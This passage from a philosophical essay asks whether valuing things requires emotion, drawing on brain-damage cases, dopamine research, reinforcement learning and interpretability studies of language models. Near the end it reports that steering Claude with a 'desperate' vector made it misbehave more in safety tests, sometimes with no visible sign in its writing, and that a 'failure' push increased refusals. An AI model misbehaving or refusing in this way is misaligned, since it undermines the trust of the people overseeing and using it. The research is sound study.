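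Studies of people whose bodies send fewer signals to the brain test the body loop more directly. Fernie and Tunney cite studies of patients with spinal cord damage or autonomic nervous system failure, and conclude that people can learn the game without the bodily reactions. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) treats Damasio's hypothesis as a weakened revival of the James-Lange theory, which holds that emotional feelings depend on feedback from the body. It calls the evidence against an important role for such feedback "rather overwhelming".

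Damasio can answer that these patients use the "as if" loop. This protects the hypothesis, but if a marker needs neither a bodily change nor a conscious feeling, it is hard to say what evidence would show that someone had decided without a marker.

It is also unclear how well healthy people play. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* (2022) concludes that the players in that experiment made shortsighted decisions. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* (2015) lists the large variation in healthy players' strategies as one of the main criticisms of the task, along with doubts about whether emotions come before or after choices. It also reports the defenders' answer that these criticisms don't refute the hypothesis and that other kinds of evidence support it. That answer seems about right. The patients' difficulties are real, and Schneider and Koenigs report that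 later studies have confirmed their poor performance on the original game, but it is still uncertain whether missing emotional signals cause it.

### Which part of deciding goes wrong

Linquist and Bartol argue that "the" somatic marker hypothesis doesn't exist. They divide decision-making into five stages and find that Damasio and his colleagues have, at one time or another, given markers a role in all of them:

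- Noticing that a decision is needed. A child who got a scolding for chasing a ball into the road may feel a jolt of alarm the next time, and stop to look for traffic.
- Thinking of options.
- Deliberating, which includes finding the relevant considerations and knowing when to stop.
- Evaluating, which includes giving each option a value and ranking the options.
- Acting on the decision.

Deliberating and evaluating each have two parts, so markers could play six roles before the person acts. In each role, they might improve speed, accuracy or both, which makes 18 possibilities. They might also motivate people to act, which makes 19. In every case, markers might be necessary or merely helpful, so there are at least 38 hypotheses.

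Linquist and Bartol think Damasio's own evidence suggests that markers help with the first and last stages, though most people who cite him assume they help with the middle three. In tests, Elliot was good at thinking of options, consequences and relevant considerations, and he could answer moral questions, but somebody else always told him that there was a problem to solve and waited for his answer. In ordinary life, he had to notice the problem himself and then do something about it. The 1985 paper describes him as waking up with nothing to get him to wash, eat or go to work, as if he "forgot to remember" his goals.

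Linquist and Bartol suggest that even the restaurant story might fit this explanation. Perhaps Elliot did choose a restaurant but felt no motivation to go in, so he started deliberating again. Or perhaps his sense that a decision was needed was unreliable, sometimes failing to arise and sometimes arising for no reason. They also note that patients in the gambling task take no longer between cards than healthy people, which counts against the idea that people need markers to stop deliberating.

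The dispute matters because the argument for the necessity claim depends on the premise that only emotion can rank outcomes. If Linquist and Bartol are right, Elliot could still rank outcomes but had lost the ability to notice when he needed to or to act on the result. He would then be more like Kubala's reader, who judges the Icelandic sagas to be valuable but doesn't read them. If markers do the ranking, as Damasio prefers to think, Elliot's case supports the premise, at least for humans.

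The early tests can't settle this, because they involved only one patient and never required him to rank things he wanted for himself. A person can know what someone else, such as a psychiatrist, ought to do and still not know what he wants for himself, even when choosing where to have dinner.

Later experiments suggest that this kind of damage does affect evaluation. Schneider and Koenigs report that patients are less consistent than healthy people when choosing between pairs of foods, colours or famous people. Someone who prefers red to blue and blue to green should prefer red to green, but the patients break this rule more often. In another experiment, people ate their fill of a food. Healthy people then chose it less, as we would expect from Cabanac's work on pleasure, but the patients kept choosing it.

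These results weaken Linquist and Bartol's case, but they don't show that the patients had no preferences, since even someone who chooses inconsistently between red and green is making choices. The damage most likely disrupts several stages of decision-making, especially since it covers different areas in different patients.

### From these patients to other minds

Damasio has an argument much like the one for the necessity claim. In a passage that Linquist and Bartol quote, he says that people can put possibilities in order only by ranking them, that ranking requires criteria (values or preferences), and that somatic markers provide those criteria. The last step is a claim about human brains. Evidence from human patients can support it, but can't show that nothing else could provide criteria in a different kind of mind.

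Elliot suddenly lost part of a system that he had relied on for 35 years, and he had nothing to replace it. If emotions evolved to guide human choices, we should expect damage to them to make those choices worse. A defender of the steering account can therefore accept everything Damasio says about Elliot.

The patients also still have plenty of emotion. Many are irritable and easily frustrated, and they react normally when they lose money. The evidence that they feel less is mixed. Schneider and Koenigs cite one study in which patients reported sharp drops in negative emotion, and another in which patients responded normally when experimenters put them in various moods and had more negative feelings in general. Some patients feel less regret after a bad gamble and others feel a normal amount, perhaps because only some have damage that extends towards the side of the brain. So studies of these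 patients can't cleanly compare people with feelings to people without them. Less emotion also doesn't always mean worse decisions. Bechara and colleagues acknowledge that these patients decide better than healthy people on certain tasks.

Damasio's description of somatic markers gives little support to the claim that *feeling* is necessary. He thinks many everyday decisions involve no feeling, because markers can work unconsciously, and the "as if" loop lets them work without the body too. Even then, a marker is still a signal, learned from experience, that counts for or against an option. The mind that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, which scores its plans and learns from its mistakes, might have something that works in much the same way. If that counts as a functional emotion, the claim that emotions are necessary can still hold, but only in a form that doesn't require anything like fear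 or joy as people know them.

The patients' cases do help with the example of the woman who visits her brother every Sunday. A defender of the necessity claim said that she would not really care about him if she could never be upset about him. Elliot's history suggests that if she suffered the same brain damage, she might well stop visiting. She might forget, or set out and turn back, or lend her savings to a stranger and have no money for the bus. It would then be reasonable to conclude that her capacity for emotion had helped sustain the visits, even on Sundays when she felt nothing in particular. But if some other mechanism kept her visiting faithfully, Elliot's case would not show whether she still valued her brother.

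## Motivation without pleasure

If Cabanac is right that every decision depends on pleasure, a being without pleasure or displeasure would never choose anything. The psychologist Kent Berridge has spent more than thirty years gathering evidence that pleasure and motivation depend on different brain systems and that each can occur without the other.

Berridge calls the pleasure of getting a reward "liking" and the pull towards it "wanting", with quotation marks because he uses both words in a technical sense. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains that ordinary wanting has a goal that the person could state, whereas "wanting" is an urge that depends more on cues. The smell of frying onions can make someone "want" a burger a minute after they decided to skip lunch. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling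 disorder* notes that "wanting" can also be unconscious.

### Rats that like sugar but won't seek it

In the 1980s, most researchers thought dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. They usually measured how much an animal liked a food by how much it ate or how hard it worked for it, which assumes that liking and wanting always go together. Berridge looked at faces instead. Babies make different faces at sweet and bitter tastes on the day they are born. Rats have comparable expressions. They stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they taste sugar, and gape and shake their heads when they taste something bitter.

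For *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) injected 28 rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons. Rats with this damage can still walk, chew and swallow, but will starve to death even with food in front of them. The experimenters fed them through a tube and analysed only the 12 that never ate on their own during the tests. Eight of these had lost over 98% of the dopamine in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Three had lost over 99% both there and in the nucleus accumbens, a neighbouring area important for reward.

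When the experimenters squirted sugar solution into the 12 rats' mouths, the rats showed as many signs of liking it as healthy rats did, and more when the solution was stronger. They also reacted normally to bitter quinine.

In the dopamine-depleted rats, these faces were more than reflexes. Rats can make them by reflex even when the brainstem has been cut off from the rest of the brain, but rats in that condition can't learn to dislike a taste. Berridge and Robinson gave some of the dopamine-depleted rats a pleasant new drink, followed by an injection that made them ill. After three rounds of this, the rats reacted to the drink with disgust, just as healthy rats did.

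The most severely depleted group contained only three rats, and a rat's facial expressions are indirect evidence of what it feels, if it feels anything. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that an animal can still like food when it has lost all motivation to get it.

### Working harder without liking more

Extra dopamine increases effort. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) describes mice with a mutation that raised the dopamine between their neurons by 70%. They ate and drank more than ordinary mice. They also set off sooner down a runway to reach a piece of sweet breakfast cereal, paused less and took a more direct route. But they showed no more signs of liking sugar solution than ordinary mice did, and slightly fewer when it was very sweet.

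*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes an experiment in which rats sought out a metal rod that gave them mildly painful shocks. Normal rats avoid the rod after touching it once or twice. When experimenters stimulated the amygdala during encounters with the rod, the rats touched it repeatedly and climbed over a barrier to reach it. The stimulation doesn't increase liking, and the shocks apparently stayed unpleasant. When experimenters paired the same stimulation with either sugar or cocaine, rats pursued the one it was paired with and ignored the other.

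Researchers disagree about what dopamine does. *Putting desire on a budget* reports experiments in which changing an animal's dopamine changed only how much effort it would make for its preferred food, not which food it preferred when both were freely available. Dopamine may therefore make animals more willing to work for a reward without making the reward more attractive. This disagreement matters little for the argument about Cabanac, because on both views dopamine alters motivation without altering pleasure.

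A more relevant objection is that motivation and pleasure rarely separate in nature. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that evolution efficiently used the same genetically specified goals for both, so that animals enjoy getting what they work for. Berridge and Robinson's review is consistent with this, since natural hunger makes food both more "wanted" and more "liked". In these experiments, researchers had to use toxins, mutations and brain stimulation to separate the two. But the necessity claim is about what is possible for any being, so even an artificial separation counts against it.

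### Addiction

Robinson and Berridge think something similar happens in human addiction. On their theory, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people over-react to reminders of the drug, and the over-reaction can last for years after they quit. These people "want" the drug more and more but don't like it any more than before. In a study that followed drinkers for ten years, those who developed an alcohol problem reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

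These drinkers still enjoyed alcohol, so pleasure might have been part of their motivation. Another experiment let cocaine users press two buttons, one for cocaine and one for salt water. The cocaine dose was too low to produce any pleasure or any detectable change in the heart or circulation. The users pressed the cocaine button more, even though they said that both buttons were worthless and gave only salt water, and often insisted that they were pressing them equally.

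Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, and some drugs for it stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Robinson and Berridge report that up to 45% of patients on these drugs may develop strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or eating. Some patients crave far more of their medication than their doctors prescribe, though they don't necessarily like it more than other patients do.

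Someone who thinks all motivation comes from pleasure can reply that the pleasure is in the anticipation. A gambler may get little joy from winning but a thrill from walking up to the table. This is plausible for gamblers, and the rats' faces can't rule it out, because they show only how the rats reacted to a taste in the mouth. It doesn't fit the cocaine users, who expected nothing from either button. They might have had an unconscious pleasure, as Carruthers thinks the gut's signals about sugar are. But if a pleasure can leave no trace except the behaviour it is meant to explain, the claim that pleasure drives all behaviour becomes very hard to test.

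### Lost pleasure or lost drive

Many people with depression have *anhedonia*, which psychiatrists traditionally define as a loss of the ability to feel pleasure. Chalmers notes that some accounts put more emphasis on a loss of motivation. The two are easy to confuse. A man who has stopped going to football matches may no longer enjoy them, or he may be unable to motivate himself to go but still enjoy a match if a friend takes him.

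*Why Don't You Try Harder?* found evidence of lost drive in people with major depression. Healthy people squeezed harder when they could win more money, but the depressed people did not, though they felt that they had made more effort. Emotional arousal did make the depressed people squeeze harder, whether the emotion was positive or negative.

This experiment doesn't show that their pleasure was intact, because people who no longer enjoyed winning money would also have little reason to squeeze harder for it. Robinson and Berridge cite more direct evidence from Parkinson's patients whom doctors had described as anhedonic. These patients gave normal ratings to sugar and to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes, even when apathetic about such rewards. So at least some of what doctors call anhedonia is a loss of drive, although this finding may not apply to depression. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*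 also links dopamine to the motivational side of the condition.

Neither kind of anhedonia is a lack of affect. People with depression are often miserable, and their misery may be part of why many of them feel that life has lost its meaning.

### Patients who stop starting things

People with *auto-activation deficit* come closer to lacking affect. They usually have damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that includes the striatum. *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy* reports that they tend to stay in one place or position all day without speaking. But they can partly and temporarily become active again when someone prompts them.

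Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, describe LD, a 26-year-old kitchen worker whose heart stopped after a heroin overdose. After a 15-day coma, he spoke and acted only when someone prompted him. He could speak up when asked to. He said that his mind was completely empty and that he had no feelings, though he thought he might have some in an exceptionally intense situation. His doctors never observed any feelings in him and could not provoke any.

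After three years, LD was choosing films to watch and going shopping regularly. He had more emotions and was dreaming again. Between 15 and 36 months after the overdose, his scores for emotional indifference and loss of drive both improved by about 75%, while his problems with planning and memory hardly changed.

This is some of the best patient evidence for the necessity claim. LD's feelings and initiative disappeared and returned together. He may have done nothing because nothing mattered to him, or the same damage could have caused both losses separately. *Histamine and motivation* describes a classification that distinguishes auto-activation apathy, in which people need an outside push to begin anything, from emotional apathy, in which they have trouble using emotional value to guide what they do. If that is right, someone could have the first problem without the second.

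*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes another profoundly apathetic patient with damage to the basal ganglia. Eye-movement tests showed that this patient had become insensitive to rewards, and dopamine treatment reversed the problem. LD's doctors also tried levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, but it made no difference. Patients who look equally inert may therefore have lost different things.

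LD responded to prompts, much as Elliot performed well once somebody gave him a problem. LD's case suggests that a person who reports no feelings can still pursue a goal for a short time if someone else supplies it. It provides little evidence about whether such a person could have goals of their own. LD is also a poor model of a being that thinks clearly but feels nothing, because he said he had hardly any thoughts either.

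### Jo Cameron

Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, has hardly any bad feelings but plenty of good ones. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov et al., 2019) describes her case without naming her. At 66, she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a hand operation that normally leaves patients in severe pain. One of her hips had already degenerated severely without hurting. She often burned herself and noticed only when she smelled her own flesh, and very hot chillies gave her just a "pleasant glow".

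She inherited two genetic changes that together seem to weaken FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide. The body makes anandamide, which acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood contained 70% more of it than a comparison group's. She scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. Habib and colleagues describe her as talkative, happy and optimistic.

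The burns and cuts are what we would expect on the steering account, since Cameron lacks an alarm. Otherwise, she seems to manage well. She is active and lives with her husband. If she can't feel sad, anyone who thinks that caring about people requires being able to be upset about them has to say that she doesn't really care about her husband or her children, which is hard to believe.

However, a score of zero shows only that she wasn't anxious or depressed at the time, not that she could never grieve. Chalmers describes her suffering, fear and sadness as "greatly reduced or nonexistent", which leaves open whether she feels them at all. Because she has so much positive feeling, her case can at most show that a person doesn't need *negative* emotions to care about things.

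### Whether "wanting" is itself affect

The animal experiments and the cocaine study make it hard to believe that all motivation depends on pleasure. They count against Cabanac's claim about the role of pleasure in "any" decision, and against Hume's view that every impulse comes from the prospect of pain or pleasure. Chalmers uses the same research to argue that a being with no affect at all could be motivated.

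A defender of the necessity claim can answer that "wanting" is a kind of affect, because it belongs to the same evolved reward system as "liking" and makes things attractive. Berridge writes in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that motivation is directed towards "affectively positive incentives". If being attracted to something is itself a positive state, conscious or not, then the rats at the shock rod had lost one kind of affect and kept another.

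The defender can add that "wanting" without "liking" doesn't look much like valuing. Many people with an addiction sincerely wish to quit. They are drawn to the drug, but they don't think it is worth pursuing for its own sake. It would also be odd to say that the rats *valued* the shocks. When pleasure drops out, only a compulsion seems to remain. Elster would predict roughly this, and LD's inertia suggests that the compulsion also disappears when feeling seems to be almost entirely gone.

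But if "wanting" is an affective state, it must be good or bad for its subject, and it is hard to see what was good or bad for the cocaine users about a slight pull towards a button they thought was worthless. As with desire, calling the pull affective simply because it moved them would make the defender's claim trivial.

The critic can also point out that the wish to quit is a motive. The person has thought about its goal and can state it, and the wish often opposes the reward system's strongest pull. An emotionless being would need motives like this to have values, and the research on "wanting" gives no reason to think that they depend on pleasure. It doesn't show that they are independent of affect either, because people who try to quit a drug can usually also feel ashamed of taking it, afraid of what it will do to them and hopeful about life without it. Chalmers knows of no actual person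 who lacks affect altogether. Even LD thought that something intense enough might make him feel something.

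## Goals in machines

Every patient and experimental subject so far has probably had some affect, so their cases can't show what motives would be like without it. Many machines pursue goals and, as far as anyone can tell, feel nothing. They make it easier to see how much of what people do when they value things is possible without feeling.

A thermostat is about the simplest machine that corrects its own errors. If someone sets it to 20°C and the room is at 18°C, it turns the heating on until the room reaches 20°C. If someone opens a window, the thermostat keeps the heating on longer. This is just enough for a goal in the thin sense, but the thermostat can do only one thing. It can't find an electric heater if the boiler breaks.

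The thermostat's goal is also unclear. If someone puts a hot lamp beside it, the room will go cold while the sensor reads 20°C. One could say that its goal is a warm room and it has failed, or that its goal is a warm sensor and it is succeeding, but nobody thinks the thermostat minds either way.

### Learning what leads to reward

A *reinforcement learner* is a program that improves by trial and error, using a number called the reward that its designers attach to certain outcomes. Suppose a cleaning robot starts in the hall, goes through the kitchen and ends at its charging dock. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching the dock and nothing before that. For each room, it keeps an estimate, V, of how much reward is still to come. After every move, it corrects the estimate for the room it has just left:

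*V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]*

*s* is the room the robot left, *s′* is the room it is in now, and *r* is the reward for the move. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate α determines how far each estimate shifts. The bracketed term is the *prediction error*, the difference between how good things look after the move and the robot's earlier estimate.

Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, and let both rooms start with an estimate of 0. The dock's estimate stays at 0 because the task ends there and no more reward can follow.

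- First pass, hall to kitchen: V(hall) = 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0
- First pass, kitchen to dock: V(kitchen) = 0 + 0.5 × (10 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 5
- Second pass, hall to kitchen: V(hall) = 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25
- Second pass, kitchen to dock: V(kitchen) = 5 + 0.5 × (10 + 0.9 × 0 − 5) = 7.5

On the first pass, the robot learns only about the kitchen, the last room before the reward. On the second pass, the kitchen's higher estimate raises the hall's estimate, although the robot has never received a reward for entering the kitchen. After many passes, the estimates approach 10 for the kitchen and 9 for the hall. Something similar may happen to a dog that at first gets excited only at the park, later when it sees the lead, and eventually when its owner starts looking for their shoes.

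The estimates become part of a goal only when the robot uses them to choose, since a program that merely watched the robot could calculate them too. Suppose the hall has a second door, leading to an empty bathroom with an estimate of 0. If the robot always enters the room with the higher estimate, it will go to the kitchen. If someone then moves the dock to the bathroom, the kitchen's estimate will halve with each wasted trip but never reach 0, so the robot will never find the dock unless it sometimes tries a door at random. A robot with an up-to-date map would go straight to the dock. Having a goal is therefore a matter of degree, and Deep Blue, which planned ahead, had a goal more fully than this robot does.

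It is harder to say whether the robot *values* anything. Engineers call V a "value function", but a high V for the hall means only that reward usually follows. If the robot treats anything as worth pursuing for its own sake, it must be whatever earns the reward. The robot could value this without having chosen its reward, since people did not choose to like sweet things either.

A better objection is that nothing in the robot's choices makes the reward good rather than just less bad. Suppose the designers subtract 10 from every reward, so that reaching the dock earns 0 and every other move earns −10. If both routes take two moves, the total for the kitchen route falls from 9 to −10, and the total for the bathroom route falls from 0 to −19. The kitchen route is still ahead by 9, so the robot will learn to make the same choices. We can't tell from its behaviour whether it is seeking a treat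 or escaping a punishment, a difference that would matter a great deal to a being with feelings.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin concludes in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* that a simple network does not experience an input as good or bad if its reward arrives only after it has finished processing that input. The reward changes the network's connections, and so affects what it does next time, but not how it processed that input. Butlin does not extend this conclusion to every machine, because some networks also receive a record of their past rewards and use it in choosing what to do next.

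### Value estimates and interruptions

The value function V may be a better candidate for an emotion than the reward is. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and then took hours to choose his socks, a story much like those about Elliot. Sutskever suggested that emotions might work somewhat like a value function, though he didn't think machine learning had an exact parallel. The comparison is attractive because emotions and value functions can both give an early warning. A chess player who blunders away a queen knows before checkmate that something has gone wrong, and a person who hears a rustle in the grass feels fear before any harm occurs.

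But people can track how well they are doing without feeling much about it. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, gives the example of a chess player who follows the state of the game with little pleasure or displeasure. People can even feel worse as their prospects improve, because getting closer to what they want often makes them more anxious. And an unexpected smell can be pleasant without having anything to do with a goal. So estimating future reward is neither sufficient nor necessary for affect.

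Butlin holds that an experience is good or bad only if it is conscious, picks out something present or imagined, and motivates an action that amounts to evaluating that thing, such as continuing, approaching or avoiding. He tentatively adds that the experience should feed into further thinking instead of causing an action directly.

AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, seems to do fairly well on the functional conditions. One of its networks scored possible future positions, and the scores affected which moves it was likely to make. It was not learning or receiving rewards while it did this. Butlin thinks a deep Q-network, a kind of program that has learned to play video games, is a weaker candidate. Its last step is to score each possible action, so he compares the scores to feelings of motivation. They are closer to Berridge's "wanting" than to his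 "liking". Meeting the functional conditions would remove one obstacle to AlphaGo having good or bad experiences, but it would not show that AlphaGo was conscious.

A single score also leaves out much of what fear does on Tooby and Cosmides's theory, such as pushing aside hunger and worries about tomorrow. In a 1967 article, Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, explained why a machine might need something similar. He considered a mind that has many goals but can work on only one thing at a time. It needs a way to stop working on a goal, for example when the result is good enough or time has run out. It also needs a mechanism that monitors in the background and immediately interrupts the main task when it detects something more urgent, such as a loud noise, a pressing bodily need or a worrying thought. Simon thought that emotion does this in people.

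Simon's argument gives good reason to think that any busy agent with limited attention needs interruptions, but not that they have to feel like anything. An ordinary computer is interrupted when someone presses a key. The processor saves its place, handles the keypress and returns to what it was doing. If this counts as an emotion, then an emotion requires very little, and having one can't be enough to make anything matter. If it doesn't, then something other than emotion can do at least part of the job Simon described.

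In *Artificial Emotion* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues describe robots that move less and become more cautious as their batteries run down, although no programmer labelled this behaviour as an emotion. They call it "anxiety-like" and think it arises from consequences that matter to the robot's own objectives. But a phone that dims its screen at 10% battery behaves similarly, and few people would call it anxious. They also describe a system for robots that work with people, in which the robot's emotional state changes the order of its tasks.

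### An agent that ranks its own needs

Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, describe a program that they think could plausibly have feelings. It lives in a very simple virtual world and "survives" only by meeting three different needs. It works roughly as follows:

1. The agent infers the state of its simulated body and surroundings from limited signals. It has no direct access to either.
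2. It compares its needs with one another and with the opportunities it detects, and gives one need priority.
3. It chooses the plan that it is most confident will meet that need, compares what happens with what it expected, and adjusts the plan as it goes.
4. Meanwhile, it deals with its other needs by fixed routines, and keeps reconsidering which need should come first.

Solms and colleagues illustrate the second step with a lecturer whose bladder fills during a long lecture. The lecturer feels the need to urinate only at the end, when there is a chance to relieve it, unless it becomes too urgent to wait. They think that people feel only the need that has priority. In both people and the agent, they identify affect with changes in the system's confidence that it will survive.

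Solms and colleagues also explain why feelings might differ in kind. An animal in a burning building may be at 8 out of 10 for overheating and 8 out of 10 for suffocation. If it only tried to reduce the total of 16, it could move away from the flames, lower the total and still suffocate. So it has to treat its needs as separate categories, and they suggest that this may be why overheating and suffocating feel different. This seems to conflict with Cabanac's single scale of pleasure, but they accept that the agent must finally choose between plans using a single quantity. A designer could also prevent the suffocation by making the score rise very steeply as oxygen ran out. The example is therefore a good argument against simply adding needs together, but a weaker one for distinct feelings.

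To test whether their artificial agent has feelings, Solms and colleagues consider an experiment that researchers use on animals. Zebrafish will return to a place where they received a pleasure-producing drug with no nutritional value, and many scientists take this as evidence that the animal likes how the drug feels. Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would behave the same way towards signals that once meant a need was about to be satisfied but no longer do. They have not reported running this experiment, and they accept that passing it would prove little. An agent with no feelings and a faulty sensor would also pass.

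Their case therefore depends on how the agent works. It has only its own fallible model of its body and the world, and some states are good or bad from its point of view. They argue that a system with valenced, distinct and selectively prioritised states of this kind would have feelings.

This conclusion is premature. A car's navigation system in a tunnel also has to make an uncertain estimate of its position from poor information. The estimate is "subjective" in that it belongs to the system's model and may differ from reality, but this gives no reason to think that the system experiences anything. The agent also has needs and priorities, so it has goals in a fuller sense than the cleaning robot, but that doesn't settle whether anything is really good or bad for it.

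### Whether valuing needs a living body

Solms and colleagues say their agent has real stakes because wrong inferences bring it closer to "oblivion". But this oblivion is an event in a simulation, which the experimenters can restart.

*Are Conscious Machines Valuers?*, a 2026 article in *AI and Society*, makes a more general objection. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, even if the right computation could make a machine conscious, there is no reason to assume that its experiences would be pleasant or unpleasant. On this view, that quality, called valence, presupposes a being for whom things can be good or bad *non-derivatively*, meaning not merely because they are good or bad for somebody else. Low oil is bad for a car mainly because its owner wants to use it. Running out of food is bad for a bacterium whatever anyone else wants, because the bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself from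 what it takes in. Boden similarly said that computers can't care because they have no needs.

Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our being living organisms, but that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. Zare (2026) holds in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that a machine would need a body to regulate before its positive or negative states could have stakes for the machine itself. So a robot that had to find power and replace its worn parts might come closer to valuing something than a program on a server.

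Being alive doesn't seem to be enough for feeling, though. In *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, Thompson (2022) considers a theory on which living things create value by the way they live, and this value drives them. Even on this theory, he finds a gap between responding to things according to their value and feeling them as pleasant or unpleasant. A bacterium that swims towards sugar may respond to the sugar's value without feeling it as pleasant.

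Butlin argues that life is not necessary either. Animals have good and bad experiences connected with things other than staying alive, such as reproduction. Salmon, for example, swim upstream to spawn even though doing so helps to kill them. A non-living system could copy the internal processes behind these experiences. If conscious experience depends only on what happens inside a system, that system should have the experiences too.

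Someone who agrees with Seth can reply that the copy would not be conscious. But this does not help the argument in *Are Conscious Machines Valuers?*, which is supposed to work even if machines can be conscious. A better reply is that reproduction can matter only to a creature that already has a life to maintain. Yet people can value things far removed from staying alive. A hunger striker, for example, may value a political cause more than her own survival. Perhaps only the descendants of creatures that maintained themselves could have come to value such things, but that would be a fact about the origin of valuing and would not show that valuing consists of anything bodily.

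The objection is most persuasive for machines whose goals serve only their users. It is harder to see why the lack of a metabolism alone would prevent a conscious machine with lasting aims of its own from valuing them.

### Emotion concepts in a language model

Large language models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, have no body to maintain, but they learn from the writing of people who do. They first learn to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of mostly human writing. Recognizing whether a character is furious or calm makes it easier to predict what the character will say next. Developers then train the model to play the part of a helpful assistant.

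Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, looked for representations of emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They asked the model to write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, with a character who experienced that emotion. They recorded the network's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral text. This gave them an *emotion vector* for each emotion, a direction in which the network's activity shifts when that emotion is relevant.

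The vectors respond to the meaning of a situation as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user reported taking a painkiller and feeling great. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was a dangerous 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000, although the user expressed no fear. The main way the vectors differed from one another closely matched people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, with a correlation of 0.81. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this very surprising, since much simpler language programs might pick up a similar pattern.

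They then tested whether the vectors were related to the model's preferences. They asked the model to choose between 64 activities in 4,032 pairings, and used its choices to calculate a score for each activity with the Elo system that ranks chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (−0.74).

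To test whether the vectors affect the choices or only correlate with them, Sofroniew and colleagues added a vector to the network's activations while it processed half of the activities, and left the other half alone. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average. On the usual chess scale, that would raise its chance of being chosen from 50% to about 77%. Adding "hostile" lowered the score by 303. They tested 35 vectors this way, and those most strongly correlated with preference in the earlier test generally had the largest effects.

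In safety tests, adding the "desperate" vector also made the model more likely to misbehave, and adding the "calm" vector could make it less likely. Sometimes the model misbehaved more without any sign of desperation in what it wrote.

Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the model has functional emotions, and stress that this doesn't mean it feels anything. The term is reasonable if a functional emotion needs to play only some of the causal roles of an emotion. But they report two large differences from human emotions. First, the vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the words the model is processing or about to produce. The researchers looked for a lasting internal state that tracked an emotion throughout a conversation and did not find a convincing one, though the model can recover the information from earlier text. Second, the model uses the same vectors for the assistant,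 the user and fictional characters.

### Whether the vectors work as emotions do

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that these results fall short of functional emotion. In their view, emotions both help people interpret situations and reorganise how people respond, much as Tooby and Cosmides describe for fear, and these changes last long enough to shape what a person does over an episode.

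They accept that Claude detects emotional significance flexibly, so it partly meets the requirement about interpretation. But, like Barrett, they doubt that each human emotion has its own consistent pattern of brain activity, so they think a consistent fear vector looks more like knowledge of the *concept* of fear than like fear. They are more doubtful that the vectors reorganise anything, because the network runs a fixed structure of calculations for each piece of text. In their view, an emotion vector influences the output just as any other feature of the context would.

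The argument from brain activity is weak. Goldenberg and Gross don't require an emotion to involve a body, a feeling or even a single individual, since they think a threatened group can have collective fear. If function is what matters, it is hard to see why a machine's fear would need an internal pattern as variable as a human's.

Their argument about reorganisation is better, but a network's fixed structure doesn't settle the question. A network can run the same steps and still process information very differently depending on what is active inside it. It can also vary how much reasoning it writes before answering. When Sofroniew and colleagues suppressed the "calm" vector during a difficult programming task, the model's written reasoning became agitated, with frequent self-interruptions. This could reflect a change in how the model processed the problem or only in its tone. Goldenberg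 and Gross describe evidence that would help decide which, such as lasting changes in attention, processing speed and the kinds of response the system gives.

The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?* views the same research more favourably and suggests that Claude's equivalents of emotions help it solve complex problems adaptively. If so, the vectors would serve some of the functions that the steering account attributes to emotions in animals.

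### Preferring, judging and playing a part

Williams asks whether language models have states that work like pleasant and unpleasant ones, whether or not the models are conscious. He reviews the Anthropic study and two others. Among other things, Ren and colleagues gave 56 models pairs of conversations and asked which had made them happier or less sad. Han and colleagues trained a small model to move through a maze in which some symbols carried rewards and others penalties.

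In the maze study, which also bears on V, Han and colleagues found an internal axis that tracked whether the model was succeeding, both in the maze and on unrelated tasks such as maths problems. When they pushed the model towards the "failure" end, it became less confident in its answers, refused more requests and got stuck in loops of self-correction. They describe the axis as an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals. Williams replies that the cool-headed chess player has such an estimate too.

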